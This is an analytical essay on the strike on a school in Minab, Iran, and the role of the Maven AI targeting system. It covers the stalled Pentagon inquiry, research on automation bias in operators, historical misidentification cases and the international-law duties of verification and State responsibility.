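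News reports agree more closely on the number of children killed than on the total death toll. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 deaths in June, including an estimated 120 children, but more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children. NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* gives at least 156 deaths, also including 123 children. Iran's embassy in South Africa has said that 168 children died, probably confusing the number of children with the total. Many of these figures come from Iranian authorities, and in March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that nobody outside the regime had confirmed them.

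### An inquiry without a published report

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By early March, a preliminary internal review had reached the same conclusion. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in late June he still said, "I don't think it was us."

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to run it. The general submitted the report in April. In June, Central Command was still reviewing it, though the command had carried out the strike and would be the main subject of any criticism. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version within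 a week, and the Pentagon answered that the investigation was continuing. That month, CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said, the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

Cooper told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. This is hard to reconcile with satellite images, which show the school walled off, with its own entrances. There was a base next door, however, and American forces struck it the same morning.

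By early December 2026 the Pentagon had still not published the report, and no news outlet had reported disciplinary action against anyone. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported in September that a UN fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In November Iran said it had begun legal action in the United States and four European countries.

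### What staff expected Maven to do

The officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear where this expectation came from. The officials did not tell Bloomberg that Maven had misidentified the school, so their criticism of AI is narrower than many headlines about it.

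Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said military users often come to an understanding of such tools that differs from the contract. Some Palantir employees, including former senior officers, work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so staff could have asked them what Maven did and did not check.

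Both accounts can be true. If Palantir never agreed to check for old data, and staff believed that Maven was checking for it, then nobody was checking. Anyone who believed that Maven flagged stale records would have seen the lack of a flag at Minab as a sign that the record was current.

After the strike, Palantir built new features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of later Bloomberg reporting, reports dozens of changes by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The software now helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use, and the targeting process uses more public information. Central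 Command has also tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes show that a check roughly like the one staff had expected was technically possible within about seven months. They do not show that it would have worked in February, because that depends on what data the software could have read. With access to only the official database, it would have found one old label and nothing to contradict it. Maven still cannot correct that database by itself, so the same wrong label can come back in the next plan unless a person also changes the underlying record.

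### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon built up its civilian-harm teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 because of a mistaken identification. The programme formally began in 2022 with 200 staff, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Its teams worked with commanders on target planning and helped check that targets were military. They also helped draw up "no strike" lists, which include schools, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

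Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although Newswav reports that a handful of positions came back during the Iran operations. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site, which the officials attributed to the cuts and to a separate decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Even a fully staffed team could not have helped at Minab if planners had not shown it the targets. The review was never mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years.

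The officials Bloomberg cited left open whether such a review would have caught the error, and there are reasons to think either way. The reviewers would have mapped the civilian areas around the target and estimated how many civilians were there. Anyone doing this for a naval base in the middle of a city has reason to look for schools, and this one was easy to find. Albergotti reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. The reviewers would have been looking for signs of civilians, while everyone else in the chain was working from a military label they had little reason to doubt.

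Even the old team would have been small for the job. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, with only days to work through them, and they might have started from the same database. But they could have worked through many of the targets months earlier, because the United States had been compiling its list of Iranian sites for decades. A former adviser to the programme, who had worked as a targeting specialist in special operations, told ProPublica that he could not help thinking about what might have been. At most, the evidence shows that the military gave up a real chance of finding the school, and nobody can say how large that chance was.

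### Human error or overreliance on AI?

The press first speculated that an AI model had picked the school. Within three weeks, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign were telling Albergotti that humans were to blame, specifically the thousands who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that analysts had chosen long before. AI might have prevented the error, since it can check far more images and public records than a team of analysts. Officials briefed on the inquiry had likewise told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In the autumn, a former CIA director said at an NDTV conference that a human had made the decision with help from AI.

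Six months after Albergotti's article, officials involved in the inquiry listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, haste and the staffing cuts. They had seen more of the evidence than the former officials had, but the two groups were largely answering different questions. The former officials were explaining how people had put the wrong label in the database and left it there, and some of this happened years before the US military had Maven in its present form. The investigators were also explaining why nobody caught the label in February. People could have missed it even if the software made no mistake.

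Kevin Baker proposed a third reading in March in *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026). He complains that the public ignored Maven, the system that actually ran the targeting, and argued about whether the chatbot Claude had selected the school. In a later version of the essay, reposted by the Dutch site Palestina Komitee, he blames both the people who failed to update a database and the people who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. This fits the public facts better than blaming either the analysts or the software alone. Its weak point is the claim that Maven's speed made the difference. That would be true only if a slower process would have caught the error, and reviewers had repeatedly missed it in the years when nobody was hurrying them.

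The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade suggests some caution about the role of AI. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military wrong data about the building, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site. The airstrike killed three people. Trust in a check that someone else was supposed to have made can therefore lead to deaths even when no AI is involved. To show that trust in AI mattered at Minab, an account would have to name a step that somebody skipped, or did carelessly, because they believed Maven had covered it. The inquiry may contain such evidence, but no published account of it does.

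Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, holds the command responsible. He told Bloomberg in June that there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, some of the staff the software was meant to help were missing before Hegseth made any cuts.

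### Sorting the lost opportunities

In the Minab strike, different people could have learned about the school in different ways, which we can separate by whether the facts were shown, collected but not shown, or never collected. Nardacci's drone scenario differs because it involves a single hidden fact, the raised hands.

| Lost opportunity | Kind of fact | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's remarks of 2019 | Unshown, because they sat in an unconnected tool | Whether anyone at Central Command could have opened that tool |
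| Recent satellite images of the walls and play areas | Unshown, if reviewers had only older images | Which images the last reviewers looked at |
| The school's website and business listing | Uncollected, although anyone could find them online | Whether an analyst had found them and failed to record them |
| The age of the military label | Shown or unshown | Whether the screen gave the date of the last verification |
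| Who was using the building in February | Uncollected, as far as is known | Whether a civilian-harm review would have found out |

Targeting officials reportedly relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That would date the imagery to around early 2019, but Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images found the school's painted walls, football pitch and play markings in a picture from 2018. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show these features. Or the features may have been visible, and the reviewers mistook the site for a military compound because it was labelled as one. In that case, the reviewers had evidence of the school in front of them, and an inquiry would have to ask them why they missed it.

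A careful reviewer could have found the school with an internet search, so anyone with a few minutes and a reason to check could have verified the target. With more than 1,000 targets to approve in days, some reviewers may have lacked the time or the reason. But people chose that schedule, and they could have dropped doubtful sites from the first day's strikes or started later. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice.

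Iran's embassy in South Africa has publicly named two officers of the American warship that it says launched the missiles, and in November it threatened to find them. But the missile crew probably had less chance to save the school than anyone who had handled the target before them. No public account describes what the crew saw before the launch. If they received only coordinates, they saw none of the five facts in the table.

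## How readily do people defer to machines in lethal decisions?

Before the Minab strike, some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. Psychologists have studied this kind of trust since the 1990s, mostly in aviation, and distinguish two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by approving a target without checking its ten-year-old label because nothing on the screen marked the label as old.

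Reliable machines make these errors more likely. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more of them with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked two hundred labels and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one. Better software may therefore produce fewer wrong labels, but operators may be less likely to catch those that remain.

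In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that workload also matters, because complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with watching the machine. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Leaving people little to do tends to make complacency worse, because an operator who only approves finished recommendations never forms an independent view of the situation to compare them with. A targeting cell that must approve hundreds of targets in a few days can combine all of these conditions.

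### Students and pilots in flight simulators

The founding experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do, while the other half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse than those who did not. They missed events that the computer failed to report, and they followed its advice even when properly working instruments contradicted it. Aviation Today (2000) described the difference as large and called for concern about the design of modern cockpits.

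Professional pilots made the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerised displays through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of which group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err. That result came from an analysis after the fact, and it may only mean that careful people both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that never appeared. An operator could likewise honestly tell an inquiry that they had seen a rifle on the screen when there was none.

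In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person cockpit crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong directives. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives, but no less likely to miss events. Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent the bias.

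These experiments may overstate or understate the problem in war. A student who crashes a simulator harms nobody, so people who know that their approval will kill someone may take more care. But researchers have to make the machine fail often enough to measure how people respond, whereas a fielded system might work for months without an obvious fault, which would give its users more reason to stop watching.

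### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question using a military task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. After most of their answers, they received advice and could change their answers. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

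Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. The result for those who knew the most is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual questions about AI correctly.

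In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds analysed, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the paper's statistical model predicts that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the comparison group would follow it.

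The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and calls this algorithm aversion, meaning distrust of a machine even when it performs well. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 520 easy rounds with AI advice that the 236 cadets would have had, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change. The researchers accept that cadets who kept their answers may have been confident in them rather than distrustful of the machine.

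The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as from an AI (6.5%), so some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any adviser. They also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets were therefore responding to the claim of testing, much as officers might respond to a supplier's assurances.

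The experiment is closer to targeting than a flight simulator is, but the cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus and were not under fire. It tested only errors of commission. The three years between the surveys may also have affected the results, although the researchers argue that the task did not change. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

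### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

A larger experiment found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the system. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

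Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming, often without evidence, that operators will defer to AI, and for repeating this until it sounds like established fact. He is right that the assumption needs testing. But the experiment mainly compared trust in two sources of the same information, and soldiers can trust a machine less than a colleague and still approve most of what it recommends. The participants also knew that researchers were studying them, and they had no superior asking for more targets. The Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a very different setting, in which they approved names in about 20 seconds. Their account could be accurate despite the experiment's results, but it does not show that soldiers trust machines by nature.

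An Australian experiment tested what people do when they can see the target for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed video clips to 81 trainee officers in 2024. The trainees played a gunner protecting a patrol by remote control, and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those of an object-recognition system, some had incorrect labels, and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

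This is only partly reassuring, because in one series the trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle. When he held a camera, the correct decision was to hold fire, and accurate labels did not measurably help them make it. The researchers had warned everyone that the labels could be wrong, which may have led trainees to ignore them. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The findings apply best to an operator who has clear video and 20 seconds to watch it, and much less to an officer approving a name from a list.

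Operators may respond differently to advice from language models because it comes with a written argument. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that fluent, confident prose makes it harder for an untrained operator to tell a sound recommendation from a plausible invention. The worry is reasonable, but their evidence does not test it directly, because the crisis simulations they describe show how language models behave when they make the decisions, not how officers respond to a model's advice.

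### When people do better with help

Automated aids also prevent mistakes. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports that in the flight-simulator research, people with an aid did modestly better than people without one whenever the aid was working properly. People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's correct assessment. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

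An aid can improve people's overall accuracy even if it misleads them when it is wrong. In an invented example, people working alone judge 90% of cases correctly. With an aid, they judge 95% correctly when the aid is right, but only 60% when it is wrong. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, they judge about 93% correctly overall. If it is wrong in more than one case in seven, they do worse than they would alone.

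Even when a decision aid improves average performance, its users do worse than unaided people in the cases it gets wrong. If the aid has a systematic fault, those cases will resemble one another. A system that mistakes civil defence workers for militants, as Lavender sometimes did according to +972's sources, repeatedly puts the same group at risk. A commander choosing between systems should consider average performance, but it does not show whether an operator took enough care over one target.

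### Somalia before and after Maven

The experiments measure decisions rather than deaths, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, examines deaths from American strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because the journalist Katrina Manson reported that Maven's image recognition arrived at Baledogle airbase that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

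| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

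Other changes at about the same time could have increased both the strikes and the deaths, even without the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

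Even the number of deaths is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare them with other strikes. The study calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

More narrowly, the study's figures offer no evidence that Maven made strikes safer. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the public data from Somalia does not support that claim. The increase in strikes also fits Shereshevsky's argument that a force able to find many more lawful targets may attack more of them, so destruction can grow even if nobody wrongly defers to a machine. His argument is theoretical, and the looser rules in Somalia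 would explain the increase just as well.

A strike in Syria shows why detection and judgement should be considered separately. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were civilians on their way home from work, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. The published accounts do not say whether Maven or a person made that judgement.

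### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

The standard military example of automation bias predates all of these systems. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a symbol on the battery crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery destroyed the aircraft three minutes after the system classified it.

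Several things had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. Caplin (2004), in a ministerial statement to the British Parliament, also listed rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft, and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles programmed into the Patriot system, which covered missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might fire. FlightGlobal reported that parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the newly trained crew were working without the usual links to other units.

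The British inquiry listed firing doctrine and crew training among the contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the software, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The display also made doubt harder, because it used the symbol for an incoming missile to mark an object that had only met some very broad criteria. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures.

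The crew also had good reasons to trust the system. MIT Technology Review reported that a Pentagon advisory board credited Patriot with shooting down eight, and possibly nine, Iraqi missiles in the war. Crews who routinely waited to check for software errors might have let one of those missiles through.

It is less clear that the crew were biased, because that depends on whether they had contrary information. The Patriot system had data showing the Tornado's speed, altitude and angle of descent, and that it was flying as one of a pair. If the crew could have read those data in time and recognised an aircraft, they made an error of commission. But the transponder did not respond and the links to other units were missing, so two of the best ways to discover the mistake were unavailable. The public record is stronger evidence of a failure of the whole system than of a failure of the crew's judgement.

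### When "bias" is the wrong word

An operator shows automation bias only if they could have found information that contradicted the machine. In experiments, researchers make sure this information is available. The student pilots had working instruments that contradicted the computer. Kahn and colleagues left out of their measure of automation bias the harder rounds, in which one of the aircraft's three identifying features was completely hidden. Participants in those rounds could not have checked the advice, so following it when it was wrong did not show that they trusted it too much.

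If the screen shows only the label, the operator of Nardacci's drone is in the same position as those participants. Calling the approval biased would suggest the wrong remedy, such as training the operator to be more sceptical. Alberdi (2009) similarly criticises the term "over-reliance", which can misdescribe why people make mistakes with computer support. The term leads organisations to prefer training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

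Information was also out of reach if the procedure left the operator no time to open it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may call for personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, they attribute the result to decisions higher up in the organisation, not to the operator's bias.

Operators who had access to the information can still fail in different ways. One might never open the video because the system's labels have always been right before. Another might watch it, see the raised hands and still believe the label. Psychologists may describe both as deferring to the machine, but only the second saw evidence of a surrender before approving the strike. That difference will matter when a court decides whether bias excuses a defendant.

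## Is the law broken, and must the State answer for it?

An operator who had no way of learning about a surrender may be blameless, but the strike may still be unlawful. International humanitarian law binds States as well as soldiers. A State can break it through the combined work of its planners, intelligence agencies and software, even if none of the people involved committed a crime.

### Verification, doubt and surrender

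Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and tactics. Under the rule of proportionality, they must refrain from any attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or protected, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. Failing to take precautions is a separate breach from directly attacking civilians. The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ Oral statement at HRC urgent debate on protection of children* makes the same distinction in condemning the Minab strike.

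Two other articles deal with doubt. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is contributing to the enemy's military action, attackers must presume that it is not. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it would apply the rule about persons only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment.

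The articles also don't specify whose doubt counts. Suppose a system like Lavender gives a man a score just above the threshold and an officer receives only his name. The officer has no doubt, even though the score indicates considerable uncertainty. If only the officer's doubt mattered, an army could escape the presumption by hiding scores from the people who approve strikes. It makes more sense to require the army to resolve any doubt recorded in its own system.

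The presumption is less useful when nobody has recorded any doubt. At Minab, the planners reportedly had a firm military label and were very confident in it, so they saw no question about a school's use to resolve. The presumption helps only after someone has found a reason to think the building may be a school, and finding that reason is the purpose of the duty to verify.

Article 41 protects a person who is recognised as hors de combat, or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. A State therefore cannot defend a strike merely by showing that the operator did not notice the surrender. In Nardacci's drone scenario, if the camera recorded the raised hands, the State's forces held images from which a person could have recognised a surrender. One could argue that "the circumstances" are those of the operator, who saw only a label. The drafters probably had in mind soldiers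 looking at one another, and the text does not settle what happens when an army's sensors record more than its operator sees. But if only the operator's view counted, an army would again benefit from showing its operators less. If the sensors never recorded the raised hands, the case for a breach of Article 41 is much weaker.

### Rules for a State outside the Protocol

The United States and Iran signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran therefore examined the Minab strike under the 1949 Geneva Conventions and customary international law, as The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* explains. Customary law binds States because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law.

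*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) says the duty to verify is likely to be one of these rules and to apply in civil wars as well as wars between States. The duty to spare people who surrender is even better established, because the United States has also accepted it by treaty. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered, and forbid declaring that no quarter will be given, meaning that no survivors will be spared. Defense Secretary Hegseth has promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies", which the University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* treats as an order to deny quarter. Whether a public remark of this kind amounts to an order is debatable, but what soldiers understood him to mean matters for Article 41.

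The United States has disputed the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt more than the other rules. In earlier versions of its law of war manual, the Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The department reversed this position in July 2023, and the revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

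The manual's rule is still weaker than the Protocol's, under which doubt keeps the protection in place. The manual allows contrary information to remove protection, and the quoted rule does not specify how good that information must be. Government lawyers could argue that the IRGC label at Minab was enough. The reply would be that the manual also requires feasible precautions, and that a commander cannot meet that requirement by reading one old database entry when a website and recent images were available.

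### When do feasible precautions begin?

Most of these arguments depend on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. Later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined, define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, "taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time". Many States use the same definition for attacks in general.

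The words "at the time" support a narrow reading, on which lawyers judge feasibility by the staff, sensors and minutes that the attackers had at the moment of attack. The structure of Article 57 gives this reading some support, because its detailed duties begin "With respect to attacks" and the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, which do not include buying or designing software. If feasibility also depended on years of earlier procurement, any army with a small budget might be breaking the law whenever it fought, yet States have never accepted a general duty to buy the best available sensors.

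But the narrow reading has the odd result that a State could remove the choice to verify from its targeting chain and then plead that there was no time. Suppose an army gives each operator 20 seconds per target and no way to open the intelligence file. The operator can verify almost nothing, so almost nothing is feasible, and the army has complied. If it then cuts the time to 10 seconds, its duty shrinks again.

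The text also gives good reasons to look further back. Article 57 applies to those who "plan" an attack as well as those who decide on it, so planning counts even on a strict reading, and the disagreement is about how early planning starts. The duty to take precautions in choosing weapons and tactics concerns decisions often made well before the attack. Article 57 also opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, a broader term than attacks. Article 80 requires parties to take all necessary measures to carry out their obligations and to supervise their execution.

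There is also some support outside the treaty. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, but has some discretion over which resources to use. Under the general law of State responsibility, a State cannot excuse a breach by pleading force majeure, an irresistible event that makes compliance impossible, if its own conduct caused the situation. By analogy, it would be strange if a State could rely on a shortage of time that it had created.

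The broad reading is more persuasive, provided that lawyers ask what was feasible for each person at the time of their decision. They would ask the commander who set the pace whether a slower one was possible, and the officials who approved the screen whether it could have shown the date of the last check. A shortage forced on an army by its enemy would count in its favour, and it would not have to verify targets with drones it did not have. But it would have to justify a shortage it chose, for example if it had images and kept them from the reviewers.

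Even on this reading, installing a bad interface would probably not breach Article 57 by itself. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between States, held in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube that preparing a wrongful act is different from committing it. The breach would come when forces attacked without taking all feasible precautions, and the earlier design choices would help to prove it. A State could breach other duties sooner, such as the duty to supervise under Article 80 or the duty to review the legality of a new weapon.

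Minab does not require the broad reading in its fullest form, because the planners had days, or arguably years, to verify a fixed site. The broad reading matters more for fast decisions about people, where a lawyer applying the narrow reading might examine only the operator's final seconds.

### Precautions before the operator sees a target

Legal writing on decision support systems has mostly examined the operator's time, knowledge and biases. Wolf looks for precautions that do not depend on the operator, and he divides the verification of a target into three stages:

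- *Legal qualification.* Someone decides which people or objects may lawfully be attacked. The decision can cover one bridge or a whole class, such as all active members of an armed group who are not hors de combat.
- *Classification.* Someone or something decides whether a particular person belongs to that class. First, staff have to choose a method, such as having soldiers judge people they meet, having analysts read files or using software. They also have to choose which features count as evidence of membership.
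- *Identification and location.* The force finds the person it has classified as a target.

Wolf applies these stages to Lavender and Where's Daddy as +972 Magazine described them, without vouching for its account. Each stage can introduce a different mistake. If the staff define the class to include civilian officials, even a perfect classifier will select people who may be protected. The features can also cause a classifier to select the wrong people, as when Lavender reportedly selected people who had been given a militant's phone. And if the tracking tool locates only the phone, the force may attack a house when the target is not there.

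Such errors add up before an operator sees anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 people the software proposes belong to the class, and that the tracking tool finds the right person 95% of the time. Only 85.5 of every 100 proposed strikes would be aimed at a member of the class (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855). The operator would have to catch the other 14.5, possibly in seconds. If better features raised the first figure from 90 to 95, the errors would fall to 9.75 per 100 without the operator spending more time on each review.

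Wolf concludes that armed forces must apply precautions at all stages and that human oversight remains essential. This answers the argument, made by Israel and others, that one should look at the wider targeting process, in which people verify targets just as they would without AI. That argument is sound only if people still do the same verification when the number of targets rises. Wolf's framework helps a court less in deciding which precaution the law required in a particular case. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and after any mistake it is easy to think of another check.

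The rule of proportionality raises a related problem because it depends on a judgement that no database contains. Lawyers test a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same circumstances. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision support systems can reduce this judgement to a calculation. Her example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a preset number of civilian casualties that staff use when assessing strikes. Systems that produce such figures quickly and in large numbers may leave commanders less room to reason about the particular attack. As a result, she argues, the algorithm could appear to justify unlawful decisions.

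Numerical estimates can be useful. A commander who has an estimate of 12 deaths has to confront it, while one with only a vague impression of a busy street may not, and Dorsey accepts that these tools can help prevent violations. Estimates become harmful when they end the inquiry, as the alleged directive known as "Collateral Damage 5" would have done by allowing every strike with an estimate of five or fewer deaths.

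The reasonable-commander test could also weaken as the systems spread. If nearly every commander accepts the system's estimate, a State can argue that this makes accepting it reasonable. Courts should resist this argument, since a common practice can still be careless. A reasonable commander would want to know what the estimate is based on, such as whether the population figures came from a ten-year-old census. If the system cannot provide that information, the commander should have to justify relying on the estimate at all.

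### A breach without a guilty person

The main rules on State responsibility are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts widely treat their central rules as customary law. Under the articles, a State is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

Attribution is usually simple for armed forces. Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, the conduct of any State organ, whatever its rank or function, is the conduct of the State. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command and the crew that launched the missiles at Minab are all parts of the same State, so the United States cannot avoid responsibility by showing that one of them misled another. A private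 company's conduct can also count as the State's, such as when it acts on the State's instructions or under its direction or control. But a State that relies on a company's software in an attack is responsible for that decision, even if the programming is not attributable to it.

A responsibility gap among individuals does not prevent the State from being found responsible. The articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence, so fault matters only if the particular rule requires it. For the duty to verify, the test is whether the State's forces did what was feasible.

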